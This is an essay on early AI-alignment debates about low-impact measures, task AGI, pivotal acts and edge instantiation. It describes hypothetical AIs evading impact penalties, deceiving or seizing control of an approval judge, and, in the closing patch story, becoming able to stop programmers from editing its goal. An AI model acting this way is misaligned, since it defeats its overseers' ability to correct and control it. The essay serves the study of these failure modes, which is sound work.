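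Stuart Armstrong, who had made some of the first proposals for measuring impact, noticed that two AIs could defeat such a measure together. If each AI would do the whole task if the other did nothing, each could calculate that its own work makes almost no difference. Yudkowsky also recalled objecting to a proposed penalty written on a whiteboard as a fraction. The denominator came very close to zero in some imaginable universes, which made the penalty enormous, so an agent using it would have spent all its effort on making those universes slightly less likely.

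The most damaging objection to low impact concerns the effects that users want. If an AI paints people's cars pink, they should notice. But if the AI counts their surprise as a side effect, it has a reason to obscure their vision. If the designers therefore exempt everything that follows from the finished task, the AI can paint the cars with nanomachines that go on to eat bystanders, since that also follows from the cars being painted. One option considered on Arbital was to allow only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. But an AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to prevent any release of radioactivity, even if some release is typical. People can easily tell these cases apart because they know which consequences are bad, but low impact was meant to avoid having to teach an AI that.

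A fallback was to list a particular task's acceptable consequences by hand, if they were few enough, and have the AI minimize all others. For a cancer cure, the list might include people feeling healthier and more of them being alive and using resources. Alternatively, the AI could use the impact measure only to rank a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to its operators. This seems more promising than a blanket order to have little impact, because people judge which effects are good or bad and the measure only has to identify the large ones. It still fails if the AI can find a large effect that the measure scores as small.

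Arbital defined an abortable plan as one that the AI can, at any time, convert fairly quickly into a low-impact plan. If the AI has already released nanomachines, an ordinary off switch is not enough, because aborting the plan must also stop the nanomachines, which would keep running without the AI. The definition depends on a safe measure of impact, so flaws in the measure are also flaws in the definition.

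All these proposals can go wrong at the extremes, so Yudkowsky also listed mild optimization, which means getting the AI to stop once it has done well enough.

### Christiano and the pseudo-genie

Christiano doubted that having people give every order added much safety. He argued about it with Yudkowsky in a long thread under the page on task AGI. Part of that thread dates from December 2015, before the list of open problems appeared. His alternative was an act-based agent, which works from its users' short-term preferences about what to do next. He wrote in Arbital's *Act based agents* that an agent with even the vaguest understanding of humans could guess that the user would not approve of being killed.

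Yudkowsky began with a genie, an AI that takes short-term objectives from people, carries them out cautiously, and describes its plans and their likely consequences so that people can check them. He thought a genie was very plausibly much easier to build safely than a sovereign. But he gave some probability to the two sharing almost all the real difficulties, such as getting an AI to do anything one specifies at all. In that case, going on to build a sovereign might add only 1% to the difficulty.

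Christiano replied that this was the wrong comparison. He suggested starting with any genie that behaves safely with people involved and changing how it consults them. Wherever the original would consult a person, the new system usually predicts what the person would say and acts as if they had said it, but with a small probability it really asks. He called this a pseudo-genie. As far as he could see, the original's only advantage was that it never mispredicted its users' instructions.

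That advantage would take a lot of human effort, because the genie needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision. To make such a decision well, the human may need advice from other AI systems, which need humans to make decisions for them, and so on. Christiano thought that the effort could grow exponentially. For example, if each decision required three more, there would be 243 decisions to make five levels down. He also doubted that an AI could carry out instructions well unless it could predict its users about as accurately as the pseudo-genie does.

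Yudkowsky thought some things about people are much easier for an AI to learn than others. A cautious genie could make a burrito without being able to predict what humans would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. It would only have to avoid needless effects and report the large ones, even if it sometimes asked unnecessary questions. He thought it more likely than not that an AI that knows what people would count as harm, well enough that nobody needs to check, is much harder to build than the cautious genie.

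Christiano answered that he also expected prediction errors, but not disastrous ones. A system that slightly misunderstands its user does something the user did not quite want, and the user corrects it. His weak claim was that the pseudo-genie fails catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or if the original genie would also have failed. His strong claim was that, if the human behaves sensibly, the inaccurate prediction must seem obviously and badly wrong. He set aside one exception, in which the AI makes strange predictions because it suspects that it is in a simulation.

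Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the weak claim, as long as nothing else changed. But if the system really consults a person only once in a hundred times, that person has not seen the other 99 exchanges and may answer differently from someone who has. More importantly, he expected that the genies worth building would be unable to predict people reliably at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail then.

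Yudkowsky argued against the strong claim with an example of ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth contains white balls, but the AI predicts "red", which is a reasonable guess from the data even though the human sees it as a terrible mistake. The hidden contents represent questions of value that past answers do not settle.

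He also worried about small errors adding up. If a human would make an important remark in about one round out of 100, the best guess for any single round is silence. But if the rounds are independent, a real human would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of speaking up at least once in 100 rounds, while an AI that always predicts the most likely response would never predict the remark. This fault looks repairable, because the system could draw its predicted answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, so that the rare remark turns up about as often as it should. The barrels are a harder problem, because no way of using the old answers will show what is in the tenth.

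Yudkowsky's position also has a gap, because the genie has to recognize that it should ask about the tenth barrel. If it cannot predict when a human would object, it may not know which parts of its plan to bring up. His answer is to have it report every large effect, but that again depends on the measure of impact.

The thread ends without agreement. Yudkowsky suggested that he saw the problem as something like building a space shuttle, where one seal at the wrong temperature can destroy everything, and that Christiano did not see small structural faults that way. In his last comment, Christiano said that the pseudo-genie was only one step in his research plan, and that he cared about it because it gave anyone with a safe genie a fairly clear path to removing the human. He attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research rather than different levels of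 optimism.

### Whether a machine could learn all this

When the list of open problems appeared, Christiano questioned its whole approach. He wrote on Arbital that if a user asks for pink cars, an AI can take this as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve. Users dislike huge side effects, poisonous paint and people getting hurt, so he saw most of the items on the list as just things that affect users' approval. He wanted to turn nearly all of them into ordinary learning problems first and see which ones remained hard. This would turn philosophical puzzles into precise technical questions about how to score well in some training environment. He expected people in the future to have better learning methods, so he thought the present was the time to look for whatever learning could not handle. He also argued that hand-written solutions had a poor record against learned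 ones.

Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. His main concern was whether anyone could test the disagreement before it was too late. If simple systems misbehaved, Christiano could say better prediction would fix them. If they behaved well, Yudkowsky could say the test problems were too similar to the training problems. He also thought that using a powerful system without understanding how it worked was likely to get people killed.

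In the burrito example, Christiano proposed that the AI consider many hypotheses about what a burrito is and make the object most likely to be one. Yudkowsky was not sure that this would be conservative. If stale burritos were the bad examples, the AI might remove every trace of staleness and then make the burrito even less like a stale one. It might instead learn how humans recognize burritos and produce a strange object that makes them certain they are looking at one.

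Christiano (2016) then distinguished two approaches. The first, which he considered hopeless, is for the AI to generalize the idea of a burrito to new cases as its users intended. The second is to define "burrito" as whatever some judge would accept, given enough time, where the judge is a process people can actually run. An AI that seeks the judge's approval already has a reason to make things that are definitely burritos, so its designers don't have to build in conservatism separately. Yudkowsky asked what would stop such an AI from seizing control of the ratings, or from using a poison the judge's makers did not know about.

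Christiano thought the answer depended on how powerful the judge has to be. If it only needs to be modestly more powerful than the AI it evaluates, a judge that checks 1% of cases can use 50 times the AI's resources on each check and increase average resource use by only 50%. It could examine steps of a plan before the AI takes them, and inspect the AI's computations as well as its output. But the AI might still think of a deception that never occurs to the judge, even though the judge is smarter. Christiano called this the biggest open problem for his approach, so he and Yudkowsky were closer on this point than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky continued the argument in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, asking how copies of an agent that each live for one day and start out knowing only arithmetic could invent advanced methods for training neural networks.

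Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasting records are weak evidence about which of them was right. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* thinks Christiano has predicted the course of AI somewhat better than Yudkowsky, but believes Christiano lost a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. Being right about the speed of progress also does not show that an AI's mistakes about its users will be harmless.

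### Two strawberries on a plate

Much of the case for task AGI rests on the premise that a bounded task is easier to specify than human values. Readers debated this premise in 2022 in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017. The example was an order to put two strawberries on a plate, with the strawberries identical down to their cells, though not their molecules. Nobody knows how to do this, so the AI would need to be very capable, but the task is small and has an end. Some participants used "strawberry alignment" to mean the ability to get such a task done safely. They contrasted it with building an AI to carry out Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what humans would want if they were better informed.

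Vanessa Kosoy, whose alignment proposal is the subject of *PreDCA*, suspected that the order of difficulty might be the other way around. She argued that the utility function of a given agent is a natural concept and probably has a fairly short mathematical description. In her view, "put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects" only sounds simple, because "undesirable" is a complicated concept. Another participant similarly argued that nobody can define low impact or corrigibility without knowing a lot about which changes people care about.

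Yudkowsky replied that if humans had a utility function and anyone knew what it was, his theory of extrapolated volition would be unnecessary. The difficulty was getting human preferences into a dangerously intelligent system by training it at safe levels of intelligence, on a much narrower range of situations. No sensor can report what people really want, and an AI can fool the people who rate its behaviour or dismantle them. Kosoy answered that the AI could look at the past. Before anyone switched it on, the universe was already running certain programs, some of which were agents with approximately well-defined goals. Dismantling the humans afterwards would not change what those goals had been. She acknowledged that defining which programs are running, and which of them are agents, is far from trivial.

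One defender of the strawberry problem first hoped to avoid defining side effects by controlling what the AI thinks about, perhaps limiting it to what happens inside five cubic feet of space. A critic pointed out that a system working very hard on that small volume, and ignoring everything outside it, could release as much heat as a nuclear weapon. The defender replied that the AI should be only slightly smarter than humans and that its operators could work in Antarctica and watch for waste. These precautions are sensible, but the people proposing them already know what they want to protect.

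Kosoy's objection has no obvious answer where descriptions are concerned, and Arbital's own trouble with pink cars and nuclear plants supports it. A short order can need a long specification if it must exclude everything the user would hate. The better argument for starting with tasks is that there may not be time for the alternative. The same defender conceded that a safe task AGI might be harder to build than one that carries out extrapolated volition, but thought it unrealistic to get the second kind working within the few months or years after people first learn to build AGI. If the AI really does stop, people can also try again after a mistake about a plate of strawberries, which they may not be able to do after a mistake about the whole of human values.

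*Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* makes a related case for an AI whose only goal is to follow instructions. Its users would not have to specify human values precisely, and they could treat the AI as a collaborator in keeping it aligned as it grows more capable. The essay acknowledges that a superintelligence that wants only to obey a human is worrying to imagine. This is the same moral hazard Arbital described, and it gets worse as the technical problem gets easier, because outcomes depend more on who gives the orders when the AI follows them well.

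## Pivotal acts and the attempt to fix a definition

A task AGI that only painted cars pink would not stop another laboratory from building a dangerous AI a year later. Yudkowsky wanted the first task AGI to do a job that would, and he called such a job a pivotal act. Arbital's *Pivotal act* describes the central question about limited AI as how to find a pivotal act for which an AI limited to that act would be much safer to build. Safety alone is easy to achieve, since Google Maps is safe and so is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it, but nobody can use either to perform a pivotal act.

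The page currently defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Their opposites, existential catastrophes, make a large negative difference over the same period. The measure is how much of all possible value intelligent life eventually achieves. Nobody can observe that, so calling an act pivotal is a forecast that depends on what the speaker already believes about AI. Yudkowsky believed that superintelligence would determine the long-run future, so in his view an act could be pivotal only if it greatly changed that outcome.

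### Why Yudkowsky guarded the term

According to Arbital's *Guarded definition*, once someone has guarded a term by giving it a narrow meaning, applying the term to doubtful cases is "an unusually strong discourtesy". In the page's example, Alice argues that shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are an instance of natural selection, because everything happens within nature, and that a program on evolutionary biology should therefore fund her study of them. Bob and his colleagues start saying "ecologically natural selection" when they mean birds breeding in the wild. It would then be very rude of Alice to argue that supermarkets are ecologically natural too.

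Yudkowsky expected similar pressure on the term "pivotal act" from people seeking grants. He imagined a funder who fears that advanced AI will wipe out humanity and offers money for "AI safety". Applicants may be tempted to propose papers they know they can finish, such as one on self-driving trucks putting drivers out of work or on who is liable when a factory machine crushes a worker. An applicant who has to connect the trucking paper to extinction could say that unemployment slows economic growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race.

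Each step may be true, but the effect on the arms race is probably tiny, because drivers' jobs are only one of many influences on growth, and growth is only one of many influences on how countries treat each other. Yudkowsky called this kind of contribution an input into "a large pool of goodness". If such chains were enough, almost any research would qualify, and people would go back to choosing projects for the usual reasons, such as how comfortable the work is. He wanted to prevent a bait and switch in which researchers raise money by talking about extinction and spend it on work that academics would have done anyway.

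Yudkowsky argued that even if the hard problems were too hard for anyone to make progress on, the trucking paper would not be a good use of the money unless there was also no better neglected work that people could do. He conceded that nobody would need to sort projects into pivotal and non-pivotal if they could put solid numbers on each project's effect, but he did not expect to have such numbers.

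### The test cases

The trucking paper fails the test because its effect is so diluted. A theorem-proving oracle fails for much the same reason, although it would be an extraordinary machine. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at this design through an argument between two characters. Alice proposes an AI that only answers questions. Whenever Bob finds a way it could do harm, she restricts it further, until it can only look for proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. A separate program checks each proof and outputs 1 or 0, and nobody sees the proof itself. Bob agrees that this might be safe, but thinks it is now useless. When Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, he asks how the answer would save the world.

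Alice says the oracle could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob thinks it would advance MIRI's own field by a week or a month, because most of MIRI's work is thinking up theorems, and it has hardly ever had an exact statement that only needed a proof. An oracle that could suggest theorems would be more useful, but it could also use its suggestions to influence the design of later AIs. Yudkowsky left open the possibility that somebody would find an exceptionally clever use for an oracle that can't suggest theorems, in which case MIRI would make it a high priority.

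A reader suggested in a comment that Bob dismissed the box too quickly. The box is roughly equivalent to a program that solves any puzzle whose answer is easy to check but may be hard to find. A user can ask whether any solution starts with 1, then ask about the next digit, and so on. Finding a solution of 100 binary digits this way would take about 100 questions. People could pose many design problems in this form. But if the AI can decline to answer some questions, it can influence which solution they get, so Bob's worry applies again.

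The page also lists proving the Riemann hypothesis, curing cancer, and making a billion dollars on the stock market as events with no astronomical significance. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of computer code, and independent mathematicians ran several proof-checking programs to verify every step. The theorem does not align any AI or stop anyone from building one, so Yudkowsky's verdict on it stands. But Williams also raises the possibility that the proof is an early warning of dangerously advanced AI. Arbital's categories sort events by their effects, so they have no place for an event that matters mainly as evidence of what is coming.

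The uploaded researchers pass the test. The task AGI is a behaviorist genie, which models materials much better than minds. Its users have it make a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. Each day outside would give the researchers about 27 years to think. They might still fail to solve the alignment problem, but without uploading, the same fifty people would be working at ordinary speed in a race with everyone else. They would also be the only uploads in the world, whereas the trucking paper adds a little to something that has many other causes. Yudkowsky thought the uploads could plausibly make the difference between achieving nearly all possible value and achieving nearly none. They would be worth much less if alignment research lacks something other than thinking time.

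Building a paperclip maximizer that improves itself and converts everything within reach is an existential catastrophe, because it also settles the future. A mass malfunction that makes robotic cars run over pedestrians doesn't qualify, because humanity would recover from the deaths.

Yudkowsky also compared AI development to dealing from a deck of cards until an ace turns up. The aces are superintelligences, red if they turn out well and black if they do not. Voice assistants and chess programs are ordinary cards, and the dealing continues after them. A joker that permanently kept every ace from being drawn would be astronomically significant, though not necessarily good. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal, and this is what he hoped the uploaded researchers would do. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be well worth doing, but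 he did not count it as pivotal. A card that made the dealing 1% slower would have no astronomical significance.

The page gives no threshold between one percentage point and eighty. Eighty separate improvements of one point each would do as much as the pivotal card. Ignoring single points is reasonable advice for someone looking for the biggest opportunities, but it does not follow that small improvements cannot add up, a point critics later emphasized.

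### How "pivotal" came to mean good

Until November 2021 the page used "pivotal" for events that "will make a large difference a billion years later", whether the difference was good or bad, so a paperclip maximizer counted. Its list of pivotal events began with an AI with the wrong values taking over the universe and continued with the enhancement of human intelligence.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on communications at MIRI, found this confusing. In the conversations he saw, people nearly always used "pivotal act" for something that would save the world. If someone asked how hard pivotal acts tend to be, his answer would be very different if ways of destroying the world counted, because destroying it seemed to him far easier. He rarely needed a word that covered both. Yudkowsky had proposed "pivotal achievement" for the good kind, but few people used it, and it still contained the word "pivotal",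 which also applied to catastrophes.

Yudkowsky agreed to a change, and Bensinger edited the page on November 16, 2021. He added "positive" to the definition, moved the bad events under "existential catastrophe", and introduced "astronomically significant event" to cover both. In older discussions, "pivotal" may therefore include existential catastrophes.

The edit also removed a clause from the old definition that counted an event as pivotal if it "changes the future conditions under which a win or loss is determined". The uploaded researchers fit that clause because they change the conditions without determining the outcome. Under the new wording, a pivotal act has to secure a win or drastically raise its probability. The researchers are still on the page as an example, but they now qualify only if they are likely to succeed.

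Someone in the same discussion said that destroying every chip factory on Earth would be only a borderline case under Arbital's definition, and that every act that was both pivotal and good seemed to depend on solving alignment. The second claim is not quite right, because the page's first example of a potential pivotal act, making some humans much more intelligent than anyone alive, might not require AI. But the page's other examples are all jobs for a task AGI, which would need to reliably do what its users ask.

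### Spread, stretching and the trouble with a catchy phrase

The edit came just as the term was reaching a larger audience. Raemon (2022), a member of the LessWrong team, recalled in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* that Arbital's page dated from 2015 but that he first heard people discuss the idea in 2020. It spread quickly once MIRI released its 2021 conversations, a series of discussions between Yudkowsky and other researchers. Raemon thought most people had picked up the term from context and never read the page. They were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades, the kind of stretching Yudkowsky had tried to prevent.

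One commenter pointed out that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for using it. If that plan would succeed provided humanity survived for six years after the first AGI, an act that secured those six years would be enough. Without such a plan, the act must be able to hold AGI back for as long as necessary, and the commenter thought that most of Yudkowsky's own examples were of this open-ended kind. Another reader's standard example was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time, on the assumption that the problem will be much easier once people know what AGI looks like. Raemon replied that the people he had in mind had no plan for what to do with the delay, and that when he had mentioned this to them in person, it seemed new to them.

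Other readers blamed the name. One wrote that "pivotal act" sounds like a phrase a literature professor or a journalist would make up, and that people were bound to use it loosely. This reader proposed defining the concept under a nonsense word first, then giving it a name too dull and specific for anyone to borrow, perhaps "gigayear benefit". Raemon mostly agreed, though he expected people to misuse even odd-sounding jargon to seem clever. Someone else suggested acronyms, because nobody thinks they know what an unfamiliar acronym stands for. The objection was that acronyms soon become hard to tell apart. A more pessimistic reader thought no name could work, since the meaning of jargon always depends on context, and advised writers to spell out what they mean when they first use a term.

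The harshest comment came from a reader who had opened Arbital's page on Raemon's recommendation and given up partway through. This reader had never heard of a guarded term and argued that a few people could not make something rude by announcing that it was, because rudeness requires wider social agreement. The reader also objected that the page presented its terms as the settled usage of "AI alignment researchers", which the reader was fairly sure meant about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office.

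The complaint about clutter is accurate, since the opening paragraphs introduce nine terms, including two abbreviations and two expressions that readers are told not to use. Some of the clutter comes from the 2021 edit, because retiring the old vocabulary required explaining it.

Raemon thought the reader had overreacted, since Arbital had always been unfinished and Yudkowsky seemed to have been writing background reading for a community he hoped to build. Raemon also found it strange to refuse to find out what Yudkowsky meant by pivotal acts, when people were discussing the idea only because he had thought it important. Another participant asked how a field could ever have precise technical terms if everyone was free to loosen their meanings, and suggested politely asking readers not to use this one in other ways.

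A request seems more likely to work than a rule of etiquette, but both have to reach the people who use the term. Most of them had heard "pivotal act" in conversation, where nothing shows that it has a special definition. The misunderstanding continued after Raemon's post. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, found that many people took the phrase to mean using AGI to take over the world.

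An online FAQ, *What are "pivotal acts"?*, treats the wider usage as normal. It says that people would typically count a human attack on a single AI laboratory as a possible pivotal act, but that Yudkowsky would not, because he meant acts that use powerful AI. That explanation is narrower than Arbital's page, which does not require human intelligence enhancement to involve AI. A better reason to exclude the attack is that other laboratories would continue their work.

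### Many small measures

Some critics understood the definition but thought the idea did harm. One of them wrote under Raemon's post that people thinking about AI risk would do better to drop the term. The critic argued that it divides actions into pivotal ones and the rest when the real differences are gradual, that it encourages people to invent heroic deeds, and that it replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one. The critic also challenged readers to name any pivotal acts from the past three billion years.

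The critic's main example was a nuclear power plant. Engineers make a plant safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that a failure in one place does not spread, rather than by relying on one strong intervention. Most of the safety comes from these measures, although a heroic team of firefighters may sometimes save a plant, and armed police could have prevented Chernobyl by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor. The critic expected the same to be true of AI. Developers would have growing commercial reasons to solve parts of the alignment problem, because aligned systems perform better. With enough forces of this kind, the world might move onto a safe path without any event that looked decisive at the time, although the critic did not claim that commercial incentives alone would be enough.

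Bensinger thought these arguments were far too general. Heroes may be rare and complex situations may usually change gradually, he argued, but people who rely on such rules will die in the one exception. In his view, the lack of past pivotal acts proves little, because AGI is new and its behavior will depend on facts about computer science and engineering rather than on precedent. He believed that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from there to a good future unless people deliberately act. He also thought that pivotal acts only look harder than gradual improvement because they are concrete, while people who stay vague can feel hopeful without facing the trade-offs in an actual plan.

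The critic protested that Bensinger had misread a claim about where most safety comes from as a claim that heroism never matters. Bensinger and Yudkowsky also tended to make one sharp division after another. They separated systems that can perform a pivotal act from systems that cannot, then assumed that a tool for understanding the weak ones would not help with the strong ones, and ended up treating nearly every question about AI as a yes-or-no question.

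Whether small measures add up depends largely on whether they fail together. If five safeguards each catch 90% of failures and are independent, only one failure in 100,000 gets past all of them. If the same cause defeats all five at once, they are no better than one. Nuclear engineers can learn about common causes from accidents and near misses at other plants. A superintelligence that understood all its safeguards would be a common cause of failure, and people might not get another chance to learn from it. The nuclear example is therefore strong for AI systems whose failures people can survive and study, but much weaker for the systems Bensinger had in mind. He and the critic were partly disagreeing about how much of the danger comes from each kind of system.

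Raemon was unsure who was right, but he thought that people who rejected the idea should stop using the term rather than weaken its meaning. But many vague plans sound helpful and still leave the world in danger, even when combined. The objection left much of the idea intact, since the critic agreed that it was worth asking what safe end state a plan leads to.

### Critch's pivotal processes

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, did not object to large changes but was concerned about who would make them. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch (2022) distinguished a pivotal outcome, a state of the world that puts humanity on a safer path, from the act of any single person, institution or AI. Several states and companies could each bring about part of the outcome through what he called a pivotal process.

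Critch's example was an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices can disable any computers that appear to be running rogue AI by emitting an electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, and a pivotal process if many governments and companies separately designed the devices and installed them in their own territory. Critch did not argue that this system would be enough to make the world safe, or that humanity would manage the coordination.

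Critch was answering Yudkowsky's essay "AGI Ruin", which argued that no AI is both too weak to be dangerous and strong enough to stop every other AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's example of a strong enough act was burning all GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI. Critch agreed that no weak act would be enough, and took this as a reason why nobody should attempt a pivotal act alone.

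A laboratory known to be planning to burn everyone's chips would frighten its competitors, giving them more reason to carry out a pivotal act of their own first. It would also have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. The laboratory could not be sure that these people would respect its own rules, and might wonder whether one of them would leave with the AI on a thumb drive. Critch was glad that, as far as he knew, no successful AGI laboratory was planning a pivotal act on its own.

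Yudkowsky replied by asking what "way more secure" meant, who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary. A vague plan sounds less scary, but nobody can tell whether it is until its author fills in the details.

Other commenters tried to do that. One argued that engineers can already build computers that are practically impossible to hack, by using fixed code, duplicated hardware and very few inputs. Another doubted that this would help here, because a system that detects rogue AI has to process a lot of outside information and receive regular updates, which makes it complex and therefore hackable. The two also considered that a false alarm could be an attack on a foreign country, if the device that produces the pulse is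 in effect a small missile and the suspect computer is in China or Russia.

These questions weaken the case for the immune system as a plan, but they do not refute Critch's argument about incentives. A laboratory that announces that it plans a unilateral act alarms its rivals immediately, even if nobody has a better idea. His claim that sharing the work makes it safer also has a limit, because the finished system would need the same power over the world's computers no matter how many institutions built it. A shared process does give those institutions a chance to object and change the design before anyone has that power. Some defenders of pivotal acts agreed that a few developers should not decide how the future goes, but they expected committees to do badly. They wanted whoever had to act to avoid making their own moral opinions permanent.

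### From pivotal acts to a global halt

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that public communication and policy had become its top priority. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about humanity solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

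The first of these changes removes most of the acts on Arbital's list. An AI-assisted pivotal act still needs an AI that its users can trust with one enormous task, and MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) reports that MIRI's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. That leaves acts that don't need such an AI. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky was also dismissive of these, because the people trying to stop AI would face opponents about as capable as themselves. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that humanity would die unless it used some new technology to keep AGI from spreading. An agreement between governments would avoid the difficulty Yudkowsky described if enough of the opponents changed their minds.

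MIRI's 2025 research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compares several routes that governments might take. One is an "Off Switch", the ability to halt dangerous AI development worldwide. Others include light regulation and a national project in which the United States builds advanced AI. The agenda calls light regulation extremely unsafe and warns that both it and the national project risk misaligned AI and war. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the institute had published an article in *The Hill*, a Washington newspaper, urging the US government to lead in coordinating a global halt. Some legislators want something similar, and *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that would ban superintelligent AI.

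MIRI's new aim doesn't fit its old definition well. Arbital lists a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case of astronomical significance, and a treaty would give its members less power than such a government would have. But a delay can count if it lasts until somebody finds a way forward, and MIRI wants that kind of halt. A treaty that countries abandoned after five years, with alignment no closer to a solution, would be one of the mere delays that Raemon complained about.

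A halt that many governments negotiate and enforce is much closer to Critch's pivotal process than to a single laboratory burning chips. So MIRI now faces the questions Yudkowsky put to Critch about who monitors the computers and what happens to countries that refuse.

Supporters of the new approach also face a timing problem. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant wanted humanity to slow AI down and work on human enhancement instead, and to consider less consensual options only if that failed. Another, who favored international agreements to ban dangerous technology, asked how anyone would know it had failed, since by the time people were sure, it would probably be too late to try anything else.

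## Edge instantiation and mild optimization

A task AGI needs some definition of success, whether its users want a pivotal act or a single pink car. Yudkowsky expected that for almost any definition people could write down, the highest-scoring result would be something they didn't intend, a problem he called edge instantiation. One way he hoped to avoid it was to build an AI that does a job well enough and then stops.

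### Why the highest score lies at an extreme

Arbital's *Edge instantiation* treats everything an agent could do as a space of possible solutions. A formal goal tends to reach its maximum at an edge of this space where the solution looks to people like a "weird extreme" or not like a solution at all.

The page's first example is the smile-producing AI from earlier, which ends up making molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky came up with it in response to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training AIs on pictures of smiling people so that they would make humans happy. The AI's goal doesn't specify small faces, but an AI that maximizes the number of smiles from a limited supply of matter should make each one as small as it can.

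Stuart Russell had described the general pattern, in which a system that maximizes some features of a solution tends to push the features its goal leaves out to extreme values. Suppose a delivery firm can divide 100 hours between driving and checking the brakes, and an AI scores each schedule only by the number of deliveries. A schedule with 95 hours of driving scores well, but the best has 100 hours of driving and no brake checks. An AI that picked at random among the good schedules would usually leave some time for the brakes, but a maximizer never would, which makes the problem worse than an ordinary ambiguity in the instructions.

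However, the push to an extreme depends on a trade-off. If skipping the checks caused enough breakdowns to delay deliveries, the best schedule would include some checks. Edge instantiation therefore mainly threatens things that people value but that use the AI's time or resources without helping it reach its goal. Yudkowsky thought there were a great many of these because human values are complex. If they were simple, people could write them down in full, and the highest-scoring outcome would be exactly what they wanted. He also relied on the orthogonality thesis, since an AI that automatically pursued what its designers intended would have no reason to go to extremes.

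None of this proves that most goals behave this way, and Yudkowsky presented it as a hypothesis. He seems to have planned to let readers vote on how probable the page's main conclusions are, but the page still has the note "insert probability bar" where three of these votes should be.

### Perverse instantiation and unforeseen maxima

Bostrom had already used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which an AI fulfils its goal to the letter in a way its designer did not intend. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes one way this can happen. A designer considers several things an AI might do, sees that the one with the highest score is good, and concludes that the goal is safe. But the AI can do something the designer never considered, which scores higher and is not good.

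At the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to maximize its progress in compressing the data from its senses. He expected such an AI to do science and make art, because both involve finding patterns. During the question period, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI could make more progress by building a device that encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Each stream would look random and be impossible for the AI to compress until it received the key, when it could compress the stream to almost nothing. The AI would make enormous progress in compression without learning anything worth knowing.

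Edge instantiation adds the prediction that the overlooked option will be extreme. One reader asked under the page whether the two ideas were distinct. They often coincide, as with the molecular smiley faces, which are both unforeseen and extreme. But an option can be unforeseen without being extreme. If an AI maximizes its exam results by copying the answer key, its designer may not have foreseen this, yet copying answers is an ordinary way to cheat.

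According to the revision history on LessWrong, the designer in an early draft chose a goal that "assigns" the intended outcome a high value. In the later text, the goal only "sounds like it should" do so. The new wording is better because designers usually test a goal on the few outcomes they can think of.

### Why patches fail

The natural response to a bad solution is to forbid it. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, the programmer wants an AI to put four buckets of water in a cauldron. To prevent a flood, the programmer forbids the AI from moving more than 50 kilograms of material. The AI uses its 50 kilograms to build another AI, which builds more of them, and together they flood the workshop.

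Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* names this pattern. If designers penalize an AI's highest-scoring plan, it will probably choose the most similar plan that avoids the penalty, since that plan is likely to score well for the same reason the penalized one did. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the new plan may also be just as dangerous.

The page tells a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. When it becomes smarter, it thinks of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a 100-point penalty for doing that, so the AI turns to cocaine. When they penalize every known drug, it plans to invent a new one. When they forbid it to drug anyone by force, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, then to run advertisements so that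 people take heroin voluntarily. After one more patch it goes back to helping landladies, and the problem seems solved. But by the time it thinks of altering human brains to produce their own opiates, it is capable enough to stop the programmers from editing its goal.

Yudkowsky expected this pattern under three conditions: the AI searches for actions that lead to some result, the domain is too rich for anyone to check every alternative, and the designers cannot state exactly what they want. Tic-tac-toe does not meet the second condition, because designers can ban the centre square and be sure that no other square has the same effect. Chess is too rich for that, but a chess program does not need endless patches, because the rules define a win exactly. The designers of the happiness AI can neither check every alternative nor state exactly what they want.

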